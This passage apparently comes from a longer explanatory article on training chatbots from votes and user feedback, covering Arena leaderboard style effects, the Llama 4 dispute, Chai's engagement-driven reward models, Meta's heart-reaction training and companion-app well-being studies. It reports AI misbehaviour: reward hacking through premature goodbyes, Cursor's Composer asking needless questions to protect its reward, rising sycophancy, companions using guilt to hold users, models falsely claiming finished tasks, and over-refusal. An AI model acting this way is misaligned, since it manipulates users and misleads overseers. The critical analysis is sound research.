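The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train six language models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to write replies that this reward model would score highly. They ran the training twice, once with prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations and once with Reddit threads. The table shows how many of the six models improved on each test.

| Test | Trained on ordinary chats | Trained on Reddit threads |
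|---|---|---|
| Recognizing jokes | 6 | 6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 5 | 1 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 5 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 3 |
| General knowledge | 0 | 0 |

The gains on jokes were small, between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points, and the best model scored 53.5% on a test where guessing would score about 50%. The losses in general knowledge were also small, at most 3 points. Truthfulness, measured by resistance to common misconceptions, fell clearly in every model trained on ordinary chats. Scott and Roberts write that it fell in all conditions, but their results show that it rose in three of the models trained on Reddit threads.

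They attribute the loss to the votes because it appeared even in models given no Reddit threads during this training. That is plausible, since people can upvote a claim without checking it. But they did not train comparison models against annotators' judgements, so some of the loss may come from the reinforcement learning itself.

Scott and Roberts built a second reward model that also took each comment's subreddit and posting time as input, which raised its accuracy in predicting votes by 3–4%. But when they trained the model Falcon-1B against it, Falcon became more toxic and more sycophantic than before any training, whereas the first reward model had reduced both. Vote totals depend partly on where and when someone posted, and a reward model that can use those facts can predict votes without learning as much about what makes a good reply.

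### Votes between anonymous chatbots

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Its voting method avoids some of these problems. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one. Neither answer has had more time to collect votes, and the visitor sees no running total that could influence the choice.

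The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

Style still helps models win votes. In 2024, the site's own researchers, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, measured its effect in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula still estimated each model's strength, but a difference in length, headings, bold text or lists could now also account for a win. They measured length differences as proportions, so 40 words against 20 counted for much more than 520 against 500. Length had by far the largest effect. When they controlled for style, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

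Arena later did the same for emojis and tone, using a language model to classify how cheerful each reply was. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point rating lead. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

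None of this proves that voters are being fooled, because a longer answer may explain more and a better model may also happen to be friendlier. The researchers point out that they only observed votes and did not test the same content in different styles. Scale AI, a data-labelling company with a rival leaderboard, nevertheless makes a similar correction. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes adjusting for length, formatting and loading time.

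### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, but the version that developers could download was different. On 8 April 2025, days after Meta released its Llama 4 models, LMArena said publicly that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was customized "to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025) reproduces both statements.

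LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. That version was one of the models that dropped in the rankings when LMArena corrected for tone. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, and several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

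Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". But according to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in a January 2026 interview that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

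### Private tests and the best of 27

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They analysed 2 million votes on 243 models and found that a few large companies could test many versions under false names and publish only the best result, which is best-of-N sampling with public votes in place of a reward model's scores.

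The study also found that the large companies received far more of the site's data. An estimated 20.4% went to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained one model on three different data mixtures. With no Arena data, it beat a Llama model on 23.5% of a set of difficult Arena prompts. With 70% Arena data, it won on 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

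LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a language model had judged those 500 prompts, so the result did not show a gain with human voters. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. It also disputed how much a company gains by picking its best version. The study gave the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena said that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

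LMArena's figure is reasonable if chance is the only difference between versions. Scores based on 3,000 votes vary by about 6 points through chance, so the luckiest of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high, and new votes would correct that. Chance was also the only difference in one of the study's own tests, in which two identical copies of a model scored 1069 and 1052, with overlapping margins of error.

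However, new votes don't remove real differences in appeal. If the appeal of 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the most appealing one will keep scoring about 40 points above the average. LMArena considers this a benefit because, in its view, a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But it is a benefit only if the version voters like most is also the most useful, and the Llama 4 case gives reason to doubt that.

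### Arena in 2026

Arena has changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that was tested anonymously gets only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive after its release. A company that lists a model shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. But companies may still test several private versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

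Style may matter more as the scores converge. In early September 2026, the top ten models scored between 1492 and 1507, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings. With a gap that small, the first model would beat the tenth only about 52% of the time, and a slightly friendlier tone could reverse their order if the site did not correct for tone.

Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. It began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and by June 2026 these sales brought in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion.

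With that announcement, Arena introduced a ranking for failures that a visitor comparing two confident replies could easily miss. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the ranking covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the first release of the ranking. Claude Fable, whose fifth version had topped the general ranking a month earlier, came ninth.

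## Chai's chatbots rewarded for keeping people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with invented characters, wanted labels that people would supply just by using the app, whereas Arena asks visitors to state which reply they prefer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first public account of a company applying RLHF methods with engagement as the declared goal.

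The experiment used a chatbot with 6 billion parameters, while Chai Research was running models with 235 billion by the end of 2025. It's still worth studying because the researchers tried several signals on the same app and reported the results of each.

### Three kinds of label

In a blog post about the method, Chai Research argued that paid annotators would be inaccurate as well as costly, because it is harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is correct. The company instead used three labels, each scoring a reply 1 or 0.

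The continuation label is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply. In a conversation with ten replies and K = 2, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. The last replies get a 0 on the assumption that they bored the user, but a reply that wishes the user good night will usually get a 0 too.

The retry label is based on a button that users press to get a different reply. A reply gets a 0 if the user pressed the button and a 1 if not. Retrying is closer to a judgement of the reply than continuing the conversation is, because the user has read the reply and asked for another, though some people may press the button out of curiosity. Chai's users retried about a fifth of replies, or 14 million a day.

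The third label comes from users' star ratings, which run from one to four. A reply is labeled 1 if its rating meets a threshold, and the researchers tried thresholds of two, three and four stars. This is the only label that plainly measures approval, and it is also the scarcest, since users rated about 1% of replies.

The reward model took a reply and the recent conversation as input and estimated the probability that the label would be 1. It was trained on individually labeled replies rather than the paired comparisons used in the Bradley-Terry model.

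### Choosing one reply in four

The researchers used their reward model to pick the highest-scoring of four sampled responses (best-of-N sampling with N = 4), so the experiment used the reward model component of RLHF but not the reinforcement learning.

The researchers kept N at 4. Raising it to 16 lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but it also quadrupled the computation required and risked slower replies. When they deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

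Irvine and colleagues A/B tested the chatbot with and without each reward model, usually for at least twelve hours. The table shows how much each reward model lengthened conversations.

| What the reward model predicted | Training examples | Change in conversation length |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | 12 million | +50.9% |
| The user does not retry | 12 million | +20.6% |
| The user does not retry | 1.5 million | +8.6% |
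| At least two stars | not given | +8.7% |
| At least three stars | not given | +9.8% |
| Four stars | not given | +1.2% |

Continuation labels performed best, as expected, because they reward almost exactly what the test measured. The four-star result had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so that model may have had no effect. Users of the app gave four stars 84% of the time and one or two stars less than 5% of the time, so a four-star rating did little to distinguish excellent replies from merely fine ones. The models that learned to avoid the rare bad ratings did better.

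Some of the gap between star ratings and the other labels may reflect the amount of data. A continuation model trained on only 125,000 examples lengthened conversations by 8.8%, about as much as the better star models. If users rated 1% of replies, the researchers' dataset of 50 million would contain about half a million ratings. Ten times as many continuation examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, whereas a reward model ten times larger added only about 5. Such results give a company a strong practical reason to train on behaviour, regardless of its opinion of ratings.

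### Long conversations and return visits

In a slower test, the researchers gave separate groups of new users either the plain chatbot or a version using one of three reward models, then measured how many people used the app on day 30. The changes below are relative to the plain chatbot. If 100 of every 1,000 people with the plain chatbot were active on day 30, a 12% rise would make it 112 and a 30% rise would make it 130. The paper does not give the actual figure for the plain chatbot.

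| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation model lengthened conversations more than six times as much as the retry model did, but raised retention only half as much. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the retention gap between these two models is probably real, but the combined model's lead over the retry model could easily be due to chance.

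It isn't clear why the retry model brought more people back. All three models reduced retries by about 8%, including the continuation model, which was trained without retry labels. The replies must have differed in some way that neither length nor the retry rate captured, but the researchers did not examine how the chosen replies had changed.

Chai's main goal was retention, and it used conversation length as a quicker stand-in. Its researchers normally ran a thirty-day test only if a model had beaten the previous best on length. Under that rule, the retry model would never have reached the thirty-day test, where it did so well. Chai did not run that test on the star models, so they too might have improved retention without lengthening conversations.

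The paper reads like an unfinished draft. Several numbers are missing and marked with an X, including the gain from setting K to 2. A note to add an explanation is still in the text. The abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest increase in the results tables is 51%.

The averages also exclude every conversation of more than 100 messages. Half of the app's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but about one in a thousand had more than 5,000, and a few conversations that long can distort an average. Excluding long conversations therefore makes statistical sense, but it also removes the ones in which compulsive use would be easiest to see.

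The researchers did not measure users' welfare, so retention could have risen because the stories were better or, as in the two-selves model, because the temptation was stronger.

### Chai's later work

A month later, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, tested whether moderation spoils users' enjoyment, which they measured by thirty-day retention. Users of the app can rewrite a chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained one model on all these rewrites and another only on those that passed a safety filter. Compared with an older baseline, retention rose by 27.6% with all the rewrites and by 20.6% with the safe ones. The largest increase, 34.5%, came from training on all the rewrites and then blocking unsafe messages in the app.

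The researchers concluded that some moderation can serve both users and the business, and their figures support that for this filter. But the figures also show that the less safe training data brought more people back, so a company that cared only about retention would have used it.

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) used a different measure, the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list of terms for sex, violence, hate and self-harm. This share fell after several updates. But a character could urge a lonely user to cancel dinner with friends without using any word on the list. The measure would also make the app look less safe when a user confided thoughts of self-harm.

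In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", and they added the average time users spent on the app as a measure. They had three small models take turns at random within a conversation, and each model read everything the others had written. This mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and time spent. However, the small models also used a reward model trained for engagement, and the paper describes no such step for GPT-3.5, so the result doesn't show that mixing models can replace size.

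By then Chai had gone beyond choosing among finished replies. According to the company's timeline, in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning to change the chatbot itself so that sessions would be less likely to end. By November 2025, Chai Research described the goal of its RLHF research as raising revenue and screen time, and credited larger models with a 25% rise in both the following month. Meta had built a larger system for tuning character chatbots to increase engagement.

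Chai has also begun to talk about protecting customers' "long-term wellbeing", a phrase its founder, William Beauchamp, used in the press release *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026). The release, which put yearly revenue at over $100 million, describes staff trying to break the app's safeguards but does not describe any measure of well-being.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examined safeguards at Chai and three other services in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers July to September 2025. eSafety reported that Chai and two of the others did not direct users to crisis support over self-harm. Chai has since limited chats with its companions to paying subscribers.

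### Companion users and their well-being

The most detailed recent evidence on welfare comes from Character.AI, another app where people talk to invented characters. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the app for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

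Participants answered six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, and the average of their answers was their well-being score. They also reported how heavily they used chatbots, how willing they were to confide in them, and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. In addition, 237 people donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages.

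Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the chatbot they used most. The researchers therefore measured companionship in three ways, using people's main reason, their descriptions and their donated chats. All three measures were associated with lower well-being after controlling for how heavily people used chatbots. The estimated difference in well-being between people whose main reason was companionship and other users was a regression coefficient of −0.48.

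Heavier use went with higher well-being in the survey as a whole, with a coefficient of 0.27. A company that looked only at this figure might feel reassured. But the pattern was different for people whose main reason was companionship, as the researchers' coefficients show:

- Among users with other main reasons, the slope of well-being against heavier use was 0.30. Among companionship users it was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, or practically flat.
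- The slope against willingness to confide was 0.08 for the others and 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 for companionship users.

Heavy use went with higher well-being except among companionship users, whose well-being was about the same whether they used the chatbots heavily or lightly. Those who confided more reported lower well-being. In the donated chats, the most personal conversations were often about emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The differences in slope are less certain than the overall gap in well-being, because they are based on about 130 people and did not appear clearly with the other two measures of companionship.

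Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause. They surveyed people only once, so unhappy people may have sought out companions and confided in them more. Three of the six well-being questions concern loneliness, support and belonging, and someone with few friends would probably score low on those before opening the app. When the analysis included the size of people's offline networks but not how heavily they used chatbots, the coefficient for companionship was only −0.22. The researchers found no sign that companionship made up for having few people to confide in.

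Public accounts have made stronger claims. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose group did the research, as saying that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI, and Zhao as saying that companies design companions to promote engagement. Both may be right, but a single survey cannot show that chatbots made people lonelier, and this one did not compare chatbots trained for different goals.

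Unlike this survey, Chai's experiments randomly assigned thousands of new users to different reward models for a month. If Chai had also asked all of them the six well-being questions on day 30, it could have learned whether the model that brought the most users back also left users happier or lonelier.

Studies that follow people over time come somewhat closer to showing cause, and their results are mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), which analyzed social media posts without random assignment, found that companion users expressed more grief and focused more on other people. They also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes exploratory research suggesting that lonely people turn to chatbots and may become lonelier as a result, although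 in one analysis heavier chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection later.

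## Meta's assistant trained to earn heart reactions

Chai lengthened conversations most when it rewarded replies that kept people writing. For its general chatbot, Meta AI, Meta tried a signal of approval instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han et al., July 2025) describes training a language model to write replies that users would mark with a heart, then testing it with real users.

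### The case for users over annotators

Meta used feedback from users because annotators' choices reflect researchers' priorities. Suppose a user wants help writing to their sister after a quarrel. An annotator can tell which of two drafts is more polite, but the user is better able to judge which one the sister would accept.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Meta, gives an idea of how much users differ. The researchers had a language model summarize the tastes of 5,000 people from their past conversations in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 60% seemed to want expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted full explanations and 36% wanted short ones. Neither a single set of guidelines nor a single reward model trained on everyone's heart reactions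 can suit all these people.

Users are also under no obligation to judge carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider the case where a chatbot shows two replies and asks the user to pick one. They model the choice as

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

where p is the chance that a careful judge would prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and someone clicking at random 50%. Cai and Li propose taking the two replies from a stronger and a weaker model, then discarding the choices of users who don't favour the stronger one often enough. But their main analysis assumes that careful users all prefer the stronger model at the same rate. A careful user with unusual tastes would look careless, so the filter could remove some of the variety that makes users' feedback attractive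 in the first place.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared the reactions people gave on their first day with whether those people were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for how many messages each person had sent and how often they had generated images.

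A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in that later week. If 30% of users would normally return, 8% higher odds means 31.6% would. A 10-point rise in thumbs-up, which OpenAI used in its April 2025 ChatGPT update, was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

Someone who gives hearts on the first day may already like chatbots, and might have returned regardless of what the replies said. The correlation between giving hearts and returning therefore doesn't show that rewriting replies to earn more hearts would make more people return.

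### The reward model

The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a user will give a reply a heart. Its input is the reply, the message it answers and up to ten earlier turns. The researchers built it from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained it on a million examples, labeled 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Only about 0.1% of ordinary messages receive a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. This inflates the estimated probabilities but should leave the ranking of replies much the same.

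A heart applies to a single reply, with no rejected alternative for comparison. A user may like a reply because of the reply itself, the topic or something earlier in the conversation. To test how much the missing comparison matters, the researchers took a public dataset of annotators' choices, removed one reply from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy in picking the preferred reply was only about 3% lower than with full pairs. The test was easier than real use because every remaining reply was labeled as preferred or rejected, whereas a Meta AI user who leaves no heart usually just didn't bother to react.

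Given one message with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the first higher 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The P[Love] score did predict hearts well when comparing whole models. The researchers averaged the scores of ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the averages had a 0.95 correlation with changes in how often live users gave hearts. They suggest checking new models against P[Love] before release, alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is optimized for it.

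### Three versions of the assistant

The researchers then used P[Love] to train a larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters. Like Chai's system, Meta's picked the best of four replies. Chai had left its chatbot unchanged, but Meta trained its model on the chosen replies and repeated the process for about 10,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Two other reward models, both trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness kept a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness and safety models did not directly penalize bad replies to prompts in the heart set. They influenced those replies only through what the assistant learned from the other prompts.

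Meta then ran a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. The table shows the test's results for hearts and the researchers' other measurements.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

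The margin of error for the moderate version's gain in hearts runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. It should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. P[Love] had risen by 18% and 33% for the two versions, somewhat more than the live rates did. That would fit mild over-optimization, but the margins are too wide to be sure.

The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Because the scores have no natural zero, it is more informative to convert the gaps into preference rates with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. The researchers attribute the loss to a limited optimization budget, because training for hearts leaves less for helpfulness and safety.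 Unsafe replies increased by about one per 75 test prompts. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes hearts rising "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length changed by 2% or less. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. By contrast, Jin and colleagues found that 85% of their WildChat users seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone, and 5% a casual, humorous one. Meta AI's users are a different group, and many of them may well want warmth. But hearts come from a small number of affectionate exchanges, and training on them changes the tone for everyone, including people who wanted a plain answer.

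The paper reports no change in retention from the live test, and the earlier correlation gives little reason to expect one. If the heart ratio counts hearts per message, the aggressive version raised it by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the whole correlation were causal, this increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

### Learning to say goodbye

Some of the new warmth was mistimed. The assistant answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

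Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The goodbye and the heart both happen because the user is satisfied and finished, but P[Love] learned only that they go together. Training the assistant to raise P[Love]'s score then made goodbyes more common in conversations that weren't over. Both heart-trained versions also asked closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often.

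Per million messages, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts and use "bye" in 7,200. If the reported rates carry over, the aggressive version would receive 1,280 hearts and use "bye" in 28,000. That is 280 more hearts and 20,800 more goodbyes, or about 74 additional goodbyes per additional heart.

The goodbyes can account for only a small part of the gain. If each extra goodbye had a 0.2% chance of a heart, twice the usual rate, together they would earn about 42 hearts, compared with 21 for the same number of ordinary messages. The remaining 260 or so extra hearts presumably came from the brighter tone or from farewells that don't use the word "bye". Meta could probably have removed most of the goodbyes without losing many hearts.

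The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts but more than 60% of its increase in goodbyes. According to the paper, the moderate version showed no visible reward hacking, but the premature farewell to the user who had just said hello also appears among the examples from that version. The milder weight made the problem harder to notice in individual conversations but did not remove it.

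### Ending too soon or holding on

A good-night message is likely to score highly on P[Love], but Chai's continuation label usually counts it as a failure because the conversation ends. Training for hearts can therefore reduce the time people spend with a chatbot, but they can find it harder to leave one trained to keep them talking.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, analysed responses to 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, including Chai and Character.AI, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. In 37% of cases, the companion tried to keep the user talking with tactics such as guilt or the promise of something they would miss by leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger drove the effect, rather than enjoyment. The tactics also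 made people more inclined to quit the app, so prolonging a session may reduce retention. The analysis didn't establish whether these replies resulted from training for engagement or from deliberate design.

Adding the two signals together might balance the average number of goodbyes. But the right time for a goodbye depends on whether the user has finished, and neither label records that. A chatbot could reach a sensible average by ending some conversations too early and prolonging others.

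*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar problem at the code editor Cursor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Meta's models trained on heart reactions had learned to ask fewer questions, but in both cases the change raised the reward without serving the user. Cursor's engineers noticed that edits were falling and changed the reward.

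### Hearts only for helpful replies

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. In its simplest form, the rule would be

reward = P[Love] if helpfulness ≥ threshold, and 0 otherwise

A cheerful goodbye in reply to a greeting would score poorly for helpfulness and earn no reward, but the same goodbye in reply to "good night" would pass the helpfulness test and keep its reward. This addresses a weakness of the original set-up, which applied no helpfulness score to replies in the heart set.

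The paper leaves this idea for future work. The idea would bring annotators' preferences back into training, because their choices train the helpfulness model, which would determine which of the users' preferences count. This seems a reasonable compromise if annotators are better at spotting a useless reply than at choosing between two good ones. It wouldn't filter out flattery that annotators also like.

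Meta became more cautious about using such signals at all. Nie and colleagues later judged models of user signals "unsuitable for direct optimization" by reinforcement learning.

### Learning from what users write

Much of the later research uses what users write instead of their taps. A complaint can show what was wrong with a reply, which a missing heart reaction can't. Complaints are also far more common than written praise. Jin and colleagues found that users tried again with some correction or comment in 26.5% of their WildChat messages and expressed satisfaction in 1.25%. One of their methods has the model rewrite its reply in light of the complaint, then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original.

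Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model altogether. After the user's next message arrives, the language model recalculates how probable each word of its earlier reply would have been if it had seen that message in advance. The training signal for each word is

ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

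In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 0.4 to 0.1, that word's signal is ln(0.25), or −1.39, and training makes the word less likely next time.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. On a standard test of replies, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. But Qwen3-4B's score on a set of hard prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

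The method could also treat teasing replies very differently than a continuation label does. In the earlier stripped-screw example, one reply held back a trick. If the user then writes "What's the trick?", the continuation label counts the reply as a success, whereas this method should make the teaser less probable and a complete answer more probable. But the method learns nothing from a user who gets a good answer and leaves, since there is no next message.

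*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used follow-up messages to train a reward model without annotators. The model matched conventional reward models on several tests, and with the same amount of data it did better when the data came from more users. However, *WildReward* counted relevant follow-up questions as positive feedback, which brings back some of the continuation label's bias.

They also found that users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. Correcting 572 such labels among 186,000 raised their smaller model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% in cases where refusing was right. It also made the model favor refusals too strongly, and accuracy fell from 97% to 72% where helping was right. Han and colleagues had found the same bias in heart reactions. A simple filter on the training data made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

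Praise has similar problems. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users tended to praise a chatbot for complying with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training on the content of users' complaints improved replies to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

Other researchers are looking for feedback that takes no effort to give. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded 59 paid participants' mouse movements as they read replies and used their webcams to track where they looked. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. A company could collect mouse movements from every user, including the great majority who never tap a heart, though few users would agree to webcam tracking.

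Even if a model predicted approval more accurately, users might not approve of what is good for them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations with Claude that risked distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. In some, people repeatedly asked the chatbot what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages unchanged. Severe cases were rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had written, and told the chatbot that the words hadn't been their own.

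## Meta's character chatbots tuned for engagement

Training Meta's assistant on hearts increased hearts most in role-play and companionship. Meta has a separate product for those uses, AI Studio, where people create characters by giving them a name, traits and instructions. Other users can then chat with these characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the language model behind the characters through fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025, in a process that Nie and colleagues call CharacterFlywheel. They define their goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth", two measures of how much people use the characters.

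Chai had a similar goal and trained its reward models on its users' behaviour. Meta recorded the same kinds of behaviour, but its main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices.

### Annotators who judge what is engaging

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each reply. A usage figure describes a group of people over a week, and nobody can calculate how a small change to the model's parameters would alter it. Meta therefore needed a substitute that could score individual replies and roughly track usage.

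Annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then rank two possible replies by how engaging they are. Some conversations are recorded; in others, the annotators chat with the character themselves and judge it turn by turn. They also flag replies that refuse a harmless request or repeat a stock phrase, and they rewrite poor ones. Meta discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model doesn't simply learn to favour replies that are long or full of emojis.

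If Meta asked annotators which reply was better, they could mark down one that flattered or stalled. When they are asked which reply is more engaging, they can only guess what would hold someone else's interest. They can probably tell a lively reply from a dull one, but they keep reading because it is their job, and they can't know whether a user would open the app again.

Annotators also often disagree. In one experiment, three of them judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained a preference model on one randomly picked judgement per pair. On new pairs, the model matched a randomly picked judgement 60% of the time, up from 59% before this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

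Meta also had to keep retraining the preference models that stood in for usage, because they went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 picked the winning reply in the next month's live annotation chats only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. Its successor, trained on the new batch, reached 64.4%.

### One cycle of training

Each new version went through roughly the same steps:

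1. Engineers collect conversations with the current version, filter them for privacy and safety, and remove near-duplicates. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, and no character may supply more than 3%.
2. Annotators judge replies to these conversations, and the engineers update the preference models. They also train smaller models on users' behaviour, for example to predict whether a user will write again.
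3. Several language models write candidate replies to recent messages. The engineers keep the highest-scoring candidate if it passes a threshold, then fine-tune the chatbot to imitate these replies. They add other training data for safety, general ability and known faults.
4. They train the chatbot further by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as the main reward.
5. The engineers compare the result with the current version, first on stored prompts and then in a seven-day A/B test with users.

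The reinforcement step treats each conversation as fixed and rewards only the next reply, so it doesn't directly train the chatbot to plan ahead to keep a user for another hour. However, a reply that teases or holds something back may still look engaging to an annotator.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on prompts from different periods. The copy trained on prompts from users' conversations with the latest version beat the other by 10.6% on engagement depth and 1.6% on engagement breadth.

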